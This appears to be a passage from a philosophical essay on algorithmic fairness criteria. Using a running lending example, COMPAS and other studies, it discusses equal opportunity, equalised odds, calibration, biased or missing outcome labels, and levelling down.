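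The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts the distinction between individual and statistical evidence, because even individual evidence relies on generalisations. A driver's safe record predicts safe driving only if people tend to keep driving as they have before. Viganò and colleagues reply that one can learn whether a particular driver does so by watching that driver over time.

If their argument works, it may support equal opportunity better than equalised odds, which is the criterion they mention. A repayer whom the lender misclassifies is denied a loan, while a misclassified defaulter gets one. If fairness requires groups to share the harm of misclassification, and an unaffordable loan does the borrower no harm, only true positive rates have to be equal. False positive rates matter too if default leaves borrowers worse off.

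### Comparing matched people

Another reply is to keep the requirement of equal error rates but compare groups only after matching their members on other characteristics, as Beigang (2023) proposes in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*. Researchers use matching in observational studies to approximate an experiment, for instance by pairing each treated patient with a similar untreated one. Beigang argues that equalised odds and equal positive predictive values no longer conflict when the groups are perfectly matched.

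For example, suppose we match 200 of the lender's applicants with strong files in group a to 200 in group b, and do the same for 200 with weak files. Each matched group then contains 260 repayers, of whom the lender approves 180, and 140 defaulters, of whom it approves 20. The two groups therefore have the same TPR (69%), FPR (14%) and predictive values.

Honenberger, Ola and colleagues tried this on the COMPAS data in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (2024). In one test, they paired black and white defendants who had the same sex, age, charge and number of prior convictions.

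| Gap between black and white defendants | All defendants | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 22 points | 8 points |
| False negative rate | 20 points | 6 points |
| Positive predictive value | 5 points | 3 points |

The gaps shrank but did not disappear, and Honenberger and colleagues conclude that this strengthens the case that COMPAS fails equalised odds. But the COMPAS questionnaire also covers employment, housing and the criminal behaviour of friends and family, so the matched defendants may still have differed in ways that affected their scores. They were also unlike defendants in general, since 51% had no prior convictions, compared with 29% in the full data.

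The result of such a comparison depends on which characteristics researchers match. If they match everything the lender uses, they are comparing people with identical files, and any lender that applies one rule to everybody will pass. Equalised odds then requires little more than ignoring group membership. If they match fewer characteristics, they have to decide which differences are legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some scholars regard income as part of what constitutes race in an unequal society. On that view, comparing only black and white people with equal incomes removes part of what the comparison was meant to test.

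Matching affects both error rates in the same way, so it gives no reason to prefer equal opportunity. It also removes the complaint of group b's repayers. Most of them have weak files, and matching compares their treatment only with that of the few repayers in group a whose files are equally weak.

### The standard for hiring committees

Critics of equal error rates as a test of fairness often hold that calibration is the right test. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, asks whether we apply it to human decisions. In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women are. A hiring committee judges 90% of the qualified applicants of each sex to be qualified, and 10% of the unqualified ones. Its error rates are the same for both sexes, but 84% of the men it judges qualified really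 are, compared with 27% of the women.

Researchers test for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. This committee would pass such a test, because changing an applicant's sex would not change its decisions. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree that the committee is unbiased. But a supporter of calibration would have to call the same pattern of decisions unfair if an algorithm had produced it. Lippert-Rasmussen finds it incredible that applicants could have a complaint against a computer but not against a committee that made the same decisions. He therefore rejects the view that fairness always requires calibration.

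He also uses Long's argument to criticise calibration. An unqualified man might complain that the women the committee accepts are more often unqualified than the men it accepts. But an unqualified woman had the same 10% chance of being accepted as he did, so he has no reason to wish he were one and, by Long's reasoning, no complaint.

Corbett-Davies and Goel give a real example of the same kind. COMPAS does not use sex as an input, and in Broward County fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A man with the same answers as one of these women would also have scored 7, so by Long's first two premises she cannot complain. Long would want to say that she can, because he thinks miscalibrated scores lead to unfair cut-offs. He could reply that she has reason to want a more appropriate cut-off, but then the test is no longer whether she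 would prefer to belong to another group.

This weakens the case for putting calibration ahead of error rates, but it doesn't show that error rates should be equal. The lender with strong and weak files would also pass an audit study, despite TPRs of 90% and 36%, because it treats identical applications alike. It would fail after a move to TPR parity, because a researcher who sent in weak files would find that the lender approved most of those from group b and none from group a. If audit studies show what we think fairness requires of employers, they count against the different cut-offs that both equal opportunity and equalised odds usually need.

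Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that neither calibration nor equal error rates are necessary for fairness, though he thinks a disparity in either can indicate bias. Fleisher similarly argues in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that the main problems with statistical criteria come from treating them as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness rather than as evidence.

The two error rates are more useful evidence together than separately, even to someone who thinks only repayers have a claim. Suppose a regulator learns that a lender's TPR is much lower in group b. The regulator can't tell from the TPR alone which problem to look for. If the FPR is also lower in group b, the lender may be using a stricter cut-off for that group, or the group may have fewer strong files. If the FPR is the same or higher, the lender's score separates repayers from defaulters less well in group b,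 and the regulator should ask whether better data would help.

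## Whether the recorded outcome shows who deserves the benefit

According to premise 2 in the argument for equal opportunity, applicants deserve a loan if they would repay it. A lender learns who repays from its records, which can be a poor guide to who deserves a loan. The records may be wrong, or they may be accurate but reflect injustice, for example if discrimination at work has left a group less able to repay. They also leave out everyone the lender refused. Hardt and colleagues advise users of their method to choose a reliable outcome and acknowledge that its measurement may be biased, but users can't detect such a bias by checking whether a classifier meets either of their constraints.

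### When the record is wrong

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) distinguishes the fact that matters for a decision, which it calls the construct, from the outcome in the data. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data only record whether the police arrested them again. The paper cites evidence that black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be arrested for the same crime.

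This could mean ProPublica's figures understate the gap in false positive rates. Suppose 200 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest did reoffend but escaped arrest, and 52% of those 200 had a higher-risk score, the same share as among white defendants who were rearrested. Excluding them lowers the false positive rate for white defendants from 23% to 19%. If the police caught every black reoffender, the rate for black defendants stays at 45%.

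Lending records can be biased too. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) discusses an example from the researcher Reuben Binns in which lenders let men, but not women, pay late. Men and women who are equally good at repaying then have different credit histories.

Suppose our lender allows group a extra time to repay, but not group b. Of the 500 people in group b it would record as defaulters, 100 would repay if they had that time. If repaying on fair terms earns a loan, 600 people in group b deserve one, rather than the 500 the lender would record as repaying. Suppose also that group a's records are correct, and that these 100 people have files like those of the other recorded defaulters, so the lender approves them at the same rate.

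Under the true positive rate (TPR) parity rule, the lender approves 400 of group b's 500 recorded repayers and half of its recorded defaulters, including 50 of the 100 defaulters who deserve loans. So 450 of the 600 deserving people in group b get loans, or 75%, compared with 80% in group a. The recorded TPR is 80% in both groups, so an audit would find no disparity.

TPR parity doesn't cover these 100 people, because they are recorded as defaulters. The lender could refuse all of them and still satisfy it. The FPR condition is the only part of equalised odds that applies to them, so dropping it leaves them with no protection. So someone who thinks that only deserving people have claims may still have a reason to keep the FPR condition, if some deserving people are recorded as defaulters.

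Whether keeping it would help them is a separate question. The table assumes that under every rule the lender approves the 100 at the same rate as other recorded defaulters.

| Rule | Approved among the 100 | Deserving people approved, group a | Deserving people approved, group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 80% | 52% | 28 points |
| FPR parity | 30 | 80% | 63% | 17 points |
| TPR parity | 50 | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
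| Equalised odds with fewer loans | 30 | 70% | 63% | 7 points |
| Equalised odds with more loans | 50 | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

Here, adding FPR parity to TPR parity does not help these people, because group b's recorded defaulters already get loans more often than group a's. Lowering group b's rate to match group a's takes loans away from 20 of the 100, and raising group a's rate instead leaves the 100 no better off.

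The condition helps when group b's recorded defaulters get loans less often than group a's. Suppose better data let the lender approve 80% of recorded repayers in group b but only 10% of recorded defaulters, while group a's rates stayed the same. TPR parity would hold, but only 10 of the 100 deserving people among group b's recorded defaulters would get loans. Equalised odds would require the lender to approve 30% of those defaulters, to match group a. Another 20 of the deserving people would then get loans, but so would 80 people who would default on any terms.

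Equalised odds cannot close the gap completely, however. Let m be the share of group b's deserving people whom the lender records as defaulters, here 100 of 600, or one sixth. If recorded equalised odds holds and the lender approves these people at the same rate as other recorded defaulters, then

gap between groups in the share of deserving people approved = m × (recorded TPR − recorded FPR)

The gap therefore grows as the lender gets better at predicting its own records. A lender that predicted them perfectly would satisfy equalised odds, but it would approve all the deserving people in group a and only 83% of those in group b. In group a, 80% of applicants deserve loans and 80% would be approved. In group b, 60% deserve loans and only 50% would be approved. Yeom and Tschantz call this disparity amplification, because the groups differ by 30 percentage points in approvals but only 20 in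 how many deserve loans. They show that equalised odds prevents it if the records are accurate, and equal approval rates prevent it if the groups are really alike. They think neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, so they also define intermediate cases using a number for how biased the records are, which someone has to estimate.

All of this depends on the 100 people resembling defaulters. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, assume instead that they resemble repayers, and reach a very different result. In their model, both groups have the same base rate, the best possible classifier makes errors equally often in each, and biased labelling turns a random share of group b's positives into negatives. A classifier trained to match these labels may reject everyone in group b. Equal opportunity discourages this, because the classifier would then have to reject everyone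 in group a as well. Blum and Stangl prove that the most accurate rule on the biased data that satisfies equal opportunity is also the best rule for the true outcomes. This holds if group b is not too large and the outcome is reasonably predictable, for example if group b makes up at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends this result to a more general model of noise.

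Equalised odds fails in Blum and Stangl's model. Suppose, for example, that the lender approves 80% of the people who deserve loans and 30% of those who don't in both groups, but misrecords a random 100 of group b's 600 deserving people as defaulters. It approves 80 of those 100 and 120 of the 400 real defaulters, or 200 of the 500 recorded defaulters. The recorded TPRs still match, but the recorded FPR is 40% in group b and 30% in group a. An auditor enforcing equalised odds would demand a change to the lender's rule, even though it already has equal approval rates across groups for deserving people and for undeserving people.

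The case for the FPR condition therefore depends on how the mistakes arise. Clerical errors may affect people at random, and then the condition does harm. But refusing late payments affects people who are short of money, whose files are more likely to resemble those of real defaulters.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

When a lender refuses someone, it doesn't find out whether they would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes two common responses. The "known good-bad" approach treats approved applicants as if they were the whole population, while "reject inference" estimates the missing outcomes.

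*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that come about only if the lender approves the applicant. In the second case, if repayment depends on chance events during the loan, there may be no fact about whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Premise 2 then can't settle whether that applicant deserved the loan.

Even if these facts exist, the lender may know very little about its own TPRs. In group b, it approves 300 repayers and refuses 650 people under its original rule. The TPR is 100% if none of those 650 would have repaid and 32% if all of them would have. The same calculation for group a gives a range of 68% to 100%. Without further assumptions, the lender cannot tell which group has the higher TPR. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how much someone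 in this position can still learn about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

Treating approved applicants as the whole population can hide a large disparity. Suppose the lender tightens its cut-offs so that 80% of the repayers it used to approve in each group still qualify. The TPR in its data is then 80% for both groups. But everyone it refused before also falls below the new cut-offs, so it approves only 512 of group a's 800 repayers and 240 of group b's 500. The real TPRs are 64% and 48%.

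Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that a rule adjusted for fairness can still disadvantage the same group as before whenever past decisions gave one group more benefit of the doubt than another. If a lender accepted only the safest-looking people in group b who would have repaid, their scores are unusually high, and a cut-off based on them is too strict for the others in the group who would have repaid.

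Kallus and Zhou tested this on records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, which exist only for people the police stopped. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon, and adjusted it so that it wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the data. They then estimated that, across the city's whole population, the model would wrongly target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of black people, 15% of black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people. Equalised odds narrowed the range to between 15% and 22%, but raised the rate for every group. These estimates assume that people whom the police stop resemble other residents of the same race and precinct in every other recorded respect. This is doubtful, because officers are supposed to stop people who look suspicious.

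A lender that keeps refused applications can sometimes correct for not knowing whether those applicants would have repaid, by giving more weight to approved borrowers who resemble them. This requires that past decisions depended only on information in the files and that some applicants similar to those refused got loans. A lender that used a fixed cut-off doesn't meet the second condition, because nobody below the cut-off got a loan.

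Equal approval rates avoid the measurement problem because they can be checked without outcome data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) considers this measure especially relevant to employment, credit and criminal justice, where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain. It considers equal opportunity more relevant to healthcare, where outcomes are reasonably accurate and a missed diagnosis does serious harm. But equal approval rates match what people deserve only if deserving people are equally common in each group, which is harder to establish without reliable outcomes.

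### Accurate records of an unjust situation

Now suppose the lender's records are accurate and complete, and only 50% of group b would repay. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi ask whether the cause of such a gap can justify requiring equal approval rates, which they call statistical parity. They build on a framework by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian that separates people's real abilities from measurements of them and decisions about them. They add a further element, the potential people are born with. Measurement bias makes measurements misrepresent people's abilities. They use "life's bias" to mean whatever leads people with equal potential to develop different abilities, such as differences in schooling or parental wealth.

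The obvious rule is to require equal approval rates if and only if the groups have the same innate potential and their recorded outcomes differ because of measurement bias or an unjust form of life's bias. The argument for this rule is that people are not responsible for such differences, because they control neither how others measure them nor the circumstances they grow up in. To apply the rule, we must decide which forms of life's bias are unjust. Luck egalitarians object to every inequality for which people are not responsible. Others think it is never unjust for parents to read bedtime stories to their children, even if this is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage.

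Hertweck and colleagues reject the rule because of two counterexamples. In the first, discrimination confines one group to polluted neighbourhoods, where more babies develop a severe disorder. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but gives the mother recurring migraines. With a perfect predictor, women in the polluted neighbourhoods would be treated more often. This gap in treatment rates results from injustice, but closing it would mean leaving some babies to develop the disorder or giving some mothers migraines for no reason. Nobody has a complaint against the perfect predictor, which also satisfies equalised odds.

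In the second example, a flood hits a city and its suburbs, and a model sends rescue drones where they are likely to save the most people. Most city residents belong to one group, and they are ten times as likely to be rescued as people in the suburbs because the city is more densely populated. Hertweck and colleagues think equal chances of rescue would be fairer here, even if no injustice led the groups to live apart. They admit that this example is less conclusive, and that fairness would have to be balanced against the number of lives saved.

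The flood also raises a problem for premise 2. If Y=1 means sending a drone would save the person, equalised odds permits most of the drones to go to the city, because more people there have Y=1. But being easier to rescue doesn't make someone more deserving of rescue. The model predicts success because success matters to the rescuers. Likewise, a lender predicts repayment because its profit depends on it, and we would need a further argument to show that repayment also makes someone deserve a loan.

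Suppose the groups started with equal potential and injustice accounts for the whole 30-point gap between them. Then 300 of group b's 500 defaulters would have repaid in a just society. If this gives them a claim to a loan, TPR parity leaves out more than a third of the 800 people in group b with a claim. But unlike the 100 people who only needed more time, these 300 would still default now, and a loan could leave them in debt.

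Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, therefore argue that people's moral claims depend both on what caused an inequality and on how the decision affects them. They find different measures defensible in different situations:

| Cause of the inequality | Effect of the decision | Defensible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement bias | Any | Equal approval rates, if the groups' true base rates are equal |
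| Unjust life's bias | Good for everyone who is approved | Equal approval rates, if the groups have equal potential |
| Unjust life's bias | Good or bad depending on the person's outcome | Possibly equalised odds |
| A model that predicts one group less well, with reliable records | Depends on whether the prediction is correct | Equalised odds |

In Weerts and colleagues' lending example, women default more often because injustice has left them worse off, so a lender wrongly refuses more women who would repay. They think that members of a group already harmed by injustice could reasonably reject a rule that reproduces it, which could justify a more lenient standard for women. This argument supports equal TPRs better than equal FPRs. Leniency helps women who would repay, but it also gives loans to more women who will default, and Weerts and colleagues assume that such loans are harmful.

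They also hold that measurement bias rules out error rates as a condition of fairness, since these rates rely on the faulty records. This is too strong. In Blum and Stangl's model, the bias makes the recorded FPR wrong but leaves the recorded TPR correct, because the mislabelled people are a random sample of those who deserve approval.

Weerts and colleagues show that the right correction depends on how the bias arose. If biased managers gave every member of a group an appraisal score that was too low by the same amount, a lower cut-off for that group would correct the error. If a disease is harder to detect in one group because more of its patients have no symptoms, equalising treatment rates would mean treating more people without knowing which of them are ill. The lender's 100 misrecorded people are closer to the second case, because a cut-off low enough to include them would also include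 many real defaulters. The lender would do better to give group b the same time to pay.

### Two scenarios with identical data

Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios to show how little we can learn about causes from the statistics. In both, the two groups are the same size, and 88% of the advantaged group and 12% of the disadvantaged group repay.

In Scenario I, the lender has a measure of each applicant's financial activity. It averages 1 among repayers and −1 among defaulters, with the same spread in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. The lender can predict repayment better by adding 1 to the measure for the advantaged group and subtracting 1 for the disadvantaged group. It could do this without asking about group membership, by using a trait that reveals it, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. An applicant whose activity measure is 0.5 then has a predicted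 chance of repaying of 95% if they belong to the advantaged group and 27% if they belong to the disadvantaged group. Hardt and colleagues say this seems like "profiling".

In Scenario II, the lender uses wealth, which alone determines the chance of repayment. Applicants with a wealth score of 1.5 have a 95% chance of repaying and those with a score of −0.5 have a 27% chance, whatever their group. The disadvantaged group has less wealth. Using wealth does not seem directly discriminatory, but it violates equalised odds. To satisfy equalised odds, the lender would have to subtract 1 from the advantaged group's scores and add 1 to the disadvantaged group's, an adjustment Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

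They chose the numbers so that outcomes, groups and scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both scenarios. If the lender approves everyone with a predicted chance above one half, these are the results in either scenario:

| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 98% | 50% |
| FPR | 50% | 2% |

A test that uses only outcomes, groups and scores can't distinguish the two scenarios. Adding the data on ancestry, financial activity and wealth doesn't help unless we know what these variables mean or how they cause one another. Both constraints have this problem, because the TPR gap between groups is the same in both scenarios, and so is the FPR gap.

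If premise 2 is right, repayers in the disadvantaged group have the same complaint in both scenarios, since half of them are refused loans they deserve. But the lender can satisfy equalised odds in Scenario I by ignoring ancestry, whereas in Scenario II it has to start considering group membership.

If premise 2 is in doubt, the data are even less informative. The wealth gap in Scenario II might result from past discrimination that gives some defaulters a claim to a loan too, or from a cause that gives nobody such a claim. The joint distribution could be the same either way. Equal error rates can therefore show that a lender treats people with the same recorded outcome alike, but not that those people are equally deserving.

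### Why a theory of desert does not identify the groups

Even if we knew exactly who deserves a loan, the argument would still be incomplete. In *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022), Cangiotti and Loi set aside the recorded outcome and define the justifier, J, as a fact about each person, such as whether a defendant is really innocent, whatever the evidence suggests. They call every other trait morally arbitrary. A procedure is group-fair in their absolute sense if equally deserving people have the same chances in every group that a morally arbitrary trait could define.

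They prove that a deterministic procedure that makes mistakes cannot meet this standard, unless it treats everyone the same. The lender's fixed cut-off illustrates the proof:

1. Everyone above the cut-off gets a loan, and everyone below it does not.
2. The lender makes mistakes, so some repayers are below the cut-off or some defaulters are above it.
3. Being above the cut-off is therefore not the same as deserving a loan, which makes it a morally arbitrary trait.
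4. Among equally deserving people, those above the cut-off are certain to get a loan and those below it are certain not to, so the procedure is unfair to a morally arbitrary group.

A lottery that gives everyone the same chance avoids this result, but it takes no account of what they deserve. The other procedures that avoid it are a perfect one and one that approves everyone or no one.

One could object that the cut-off isn't arbitrary, because people above it are more likely to deserve a loan. Cangiotti and Loi reply that sex might also be correlated with desert, yet most people would still think it unfair to decide loans by sex. They conclude that supporters of group fairness need a separate theory of which groups matter. Fair equality of chances compares only socially salient groups, and the proof shows that this restriction does not follow from the theory of desert alone.

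The proof has an exception for equal opportunity that it does not have for equalised odds. A lender that approved every repayer and some defaulters would give all deserving people the same chance, however anyone divided them into groups. It would still treat some defaulters better than others, which would violate equalised odds for some groups. But a lender that can't reliably identify repayers would have to approve almost everyone to include them all. In practice, a supporter of either constraint has to explain why a repayer may complain about having worse chances because of race but not because of a low score.

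## Whether equality between groups is the right demand

According to premise 3 in the argument for equal opportunity, people with equally strong claims should have the same expected benefit in every group. But why should their chances be equal, rather than as good as possible? A lender can always equalise two approval rates by lowering the higher one, even if this helps nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many think it shows that equality has no value in itself.

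### Levelling down in the lending example

Suppose the lender uses the FPR parity rule, and a regulator tells it to adopt equalised odds. With its current scores, it can comply by refusing 80 more repayers in group a and changing nothing in group b. Nobody gains, and the lender loses the profit on 80 good loans.

If the lender starts from TPR parity instead, moving to the version of equalised odds with fewer loans has more mixed effects. The number of repayers who get loans falls from 640 to 560 in group a and from 400 to 350 in group b, the group that the constraint was supposed to protect. But the lender also avoids 100 defaults in group b, and if default harms borrowers, those 100 people are better off without a loan. So the move levels down among repayers, but not among everyone the rule affects. Someone who accepts premise 4 will still think it worse than the move from FPR parity, because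 130 people with a claim to a loan lose it, rather than 80.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin considers a more extreme version of the objection, in which half the people in the world are blind. Blinding the other half would make everyone equal, so anyone who values equality for its own sake seems committed to calling this an improvement in at least one respect, which many people find abominable.

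### Equal opportunity can level down too

The lender can satisfy equal opportunity without taking a loan away from anyone who would repay, by adopting its TPR parity rule. But equal opportunity restricts only the gap between the TPRs, not their level. For the lender that had kept only its yes-or-no decisions, the cheapest way to comply was to refuse a quarter of the people it had approved in group a, which did nothing for group b. A lender with scores has the same incentive. If a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, raising group b's TPR to 80% leaves a profit worth 110 repaid loans, while lowering group a's to 60% leaves one worth about 535.

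Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why this happens so often. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness constraint. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, so that model usually changes uncertain predictions in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's.

Their example is a cancer-screening model that misses more future cancers in black patients than in white ones. The developers can start by flagging more black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Once flagging more would reduce accuracy too much, they can still close the remaining gap by relabelling some high-risk white patients as low-risk. This satisfies equal opportunity, but more white patients' cancers go undetected and no black patient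 benefits.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran example code from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on census income data. Equalising TPRs raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. Equalising FPRs, and therefore true negative rates, lowered the true negative rate for women, which had been higher than men's. They also cite a study by Dominik Zietlow and coauthors, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the TPR gap by lowering the average TPR of every group. Developers can easily miss this, because they often report only the gap.

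Levelling down also happens in practice. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers advertisements for opportunities such as housing, to reduce group differences in who sees them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved Meta's compliance figures but made the advertisements more expensive to run, so fewer people saw them.

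### Maximin, priority and a sufficient minimum

Baumann and colleagues treat equality as only one possible pattern for distributing benefits between groups. If the benefit is the loan and only repayers have a relevant claim, each group's expected benefit is its TPR. The patterns they discuss then become:

- **Equality:** $\mathrm{TPR}_a = \mathrm{TPR}_b$
- **Maximin:** choose the rule with the highest value of $\min(\mathrm{TPR}_a, \mathrm{TPR}_b)$
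- **Priority to the worse off:** choose the rule with the highest value of $k \times \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{worse-off}} + \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{better-off}}$, where $k > 1$
- **A sufficient minimum:** $\mathrm{TPR}_g \ge t$ for every group g

(The last of these is unrelated to sufficiency, the criterion about predictive values.) The table applies them to the lender's rules, with k = 2 and t = 0.7.

| Rule | TPR in a / b | Equal? | Lower TPR | Priority score | Both at least 0.7? |
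|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 / 0.6 | No | 0.6 | 2.0 | No |
| FPR parity | 0.8 / 0.7 | No | 0.7 | 2.2 | Yes |
| TPR parity | 0.8 / 0.8 | Yes | 0.8 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Equalised odds with fewer loans | 0.7 / 0.7 | Yes | 0.7 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Equalised odds with more loans | 0.8 / 0.8 | Yes | 0.8 | 2.4 | Yes |

None of the three alternatives gives the lender a reason to take 80 loans away from group a's repayers, but only the priority view counts against doing so, because its score falls from 2.2 to 2.1. Maximin depends only on the lower TPR, which stays at 0.7, and both rules meet the minimum.

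Approving everyone would also satisfy all three, so they need a limit on what the lender can afford. Suppose the lender must keep at least half its original profit, and that a default again costs three times what a repaid loan earns. Of the rules in the table, only the original and FPR parity meet this limit. Maximin and priority both favour FPR parity, which gives group b's repayers more loans than the original rule but leaves a gap of 10 percentage points.

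Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer setting a minimum, which they call levelling up. In their tests on the census data, raising the minimum approval rate increased women's rate until it matched men's, without lowering men's. This reduced accuracy more than an ordinary equality constraint did. The effect of a minimum also depends heavily on who sets it. If it were set at 0.6, the lender's original rule would pass, and the lender would have no reason to close its 20-point gap.

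Baumann and colleagues also suggest requiring equality only if it leaves no group worse off than it would be without any fairness requirement. (They write "better off", but only "worse off" fits their aim of ruling out levelling down.) This condition leaves two options in the table, TPR parity and equalised odds with more loans. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) has a similar safeguard for rankings, allowing a change only if the level of objections does not rise in any group.

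### Replies in defence of equality

Most egalitarians think equality is one value among several, so they can say that taking 80 loans from group a would be better in one respect but worse overall, and that the regulator shouldn't require it. Parfit (2012) replies that this does not avoid the objection, because a moral theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be implausible if it counts such a change as an improvement in any respect.

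Temkin challenges the objection's assumption that one situation can't be better than another in any respect unless it is better for someone. He thinks proportional justice is a counterexample. Many of us think something is wrong when wicked people flourish while good people suffer, even if changing this would benefit nobody. Premise 2 of the argument for equal opportunity already nearly contradicts the assumption, because it ties loans to desert. Loi and colleagues count an undeserved loan as an unjust outcome even when it makes the borrower better off. Someone who agrees with them can't also argue that a gap between groups is harmless because closing it would benefit no one.

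Levelling down also seems more acceptable when the benefit is undeserved. In the earlier example, police let off half of the speeding drivers of one race and 30% of those of another. If they started letting off only 30% of both, no driver would gain, but many people would call the change an improvement. This suggests that lowering the higher FPR is less objectionable than lowering the higher TPR, because defaulters have no claim to the loans they would lose. But the lender cannot refuse more defaulters without also refusing some repayers.

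Smilansky (2015) argues in *Reflections on Equality, Value and Paradox* that making some people worse off without benefiting anyone is a normal and even necessary part of moral practice. He still thinks the objection to doing this has force against egalitarianism.

Egalitarians also have a case against the alternatives. Suppose new data let the lender raise group a's TPR from 80% to 99%, while group b's stayed at 80%. Priority favours the change, and neither maximin nor a minimum counts against it. But repayers in group b, once as likely to be refused as those in group a, would now be 20 times as likely. If the groups are races, it is hard to believe that this gap raises no question of fairness. One can think the gap raises such a question without wanting the lender to discard the new data.

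A more practical reply is that the lender should buy better data on group b instead of making worse decisions about group a. Better data could equalise both error rates without making repayers worse off. Baumann and colleagues warn that this may not always work, because better data can still reflect inequalities in society.

Levelling down might also be used temporarily to put pressure on the lender. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare two American cases. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents equally lost access, but the closure expressed contempt for black residents. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered same-sex marriage, and many gay and lesbian people saw this as support. A regulator could likewise impose equalised odds until the lender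 improved its data. This would be hard to justify to the repayers who lost loans in the meantime unless the pressure was likely to work.

### Fairness as approximate justice

In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) argue that group fairness concerns whether departures from a just distribution fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Theories of distributive justice usually specify what individuals should receive, and if everyone received exactly that, there would be no need to compare groups. Real decisions always depart from that ideal. On this view, equality between groups is a standard for judging those departures, not an ideal for distributing loans, which is how the objection has treated it so far.

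On this view, equality can be the right test for errors even if it is the wrong ideal for distributing benefits. Suppose the ideal is that everyone has enough food to survive, which takes 10 units per person. In one group, 95% of people get 10.2 units and 5% get nothing. In another, 95% get 9.8 units and 5% get 20. The averages are about 9.7 and 10.3, so only the second group, in which almost everyone starves, would meet a minimum applied to group averages. Hertweck and colleagues would instead compare the share of people in each group who have enough to survive.

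They make the same criticism of maximin. The group with the lowest average may not contain the worst-off individuals, so helping that group can mean ignoring those individuals. They propose checking whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5% of the population, or whether the worst-off 5% of each group do equally well.

Group averages leave out less when loans are yes-or-no and of equal value, because the TPR is the share of repayers who get what they deserve. If the ideal is that every repayer gets a loan, the departures from it are refused repayers, and refusing the same share of repayers in each group gives TPR parity. If the ideal also requires that no defaulter gets a loan, approved defaulters are departures too, and the test becomes equalised odds. The dispute over premise 4 is then about which departures from the ideal can be unfair.

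Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that a test of equality can still lead to levelling down, since a lender can equalise errors by making more of them. One option they suggest is to consider only rules that pass the fairness test, and then choose the one closest to the ideal. If only refused repayers count as unjust outcomes, this favours a common TPR of 80% over one of 60%, so the lender can't satisfy equal opportunity by simply lowering the TPR. The option gives less protection against levelling down under equalised odds. If refused repayers and approved defaulters count equally, the version with fewer loans produces 600 unjust outcomes and the version with more loans produces 610, so the lender would choose the version that takes loans away from repayers in both groups.

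### When there is not enough for everyone

A lender can avoid levelling down by making more loans, but a clinic with a fixed number of appointments can see more patients from one group only by seeing fewer from another. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study the losses from requiring equal opportunity under such a limit, particularly when the decision-maker knows much more about one group than another.

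For example, suppose a clinic has 90 specialist appointments for two groups of 1,000 people each. Each group contains 100 people who are ill. Medical records for the well-documented group identify 100 people who each have an 80% chance of being ill. The poorly documented group has no useful records, so everyone in it has a 10% chance. The table gives average results.

| Rule | Appointments, well / poorly documented | Ill people seen, well / poorly documented | Total ill people seen |
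|---|---|---|---|
| Find as many ill people as possible | 90 / 0 | 72 / 0 | 72 |
| Equal opportunity | 10 / 80 | 8 / 8 | 16 |
| Equalised odds | 45 / 45 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 9 |

Equal opportunity gives most of the appointments to the group in which the clinic uses them less effectively. Eight ill people in the poorly documented group gain, so this isn't levelling down, but 64 in the other group lose, or eight for every one who gains. On the priority view, this exchange is justified only if k is above 8.

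Moving from equal opportunity to equalised odds is worse, because fewer ill people in both groups get appointments. The clinic can't tell who is ill in the poorly documented group, so ill and healthy people there have the same chance of an appointment. To match both rates across the groups, it has to ignore the other group's good records and hold a lottery among all 2,000 people. The number of appointments stays the same, so more of them go to healthy people.

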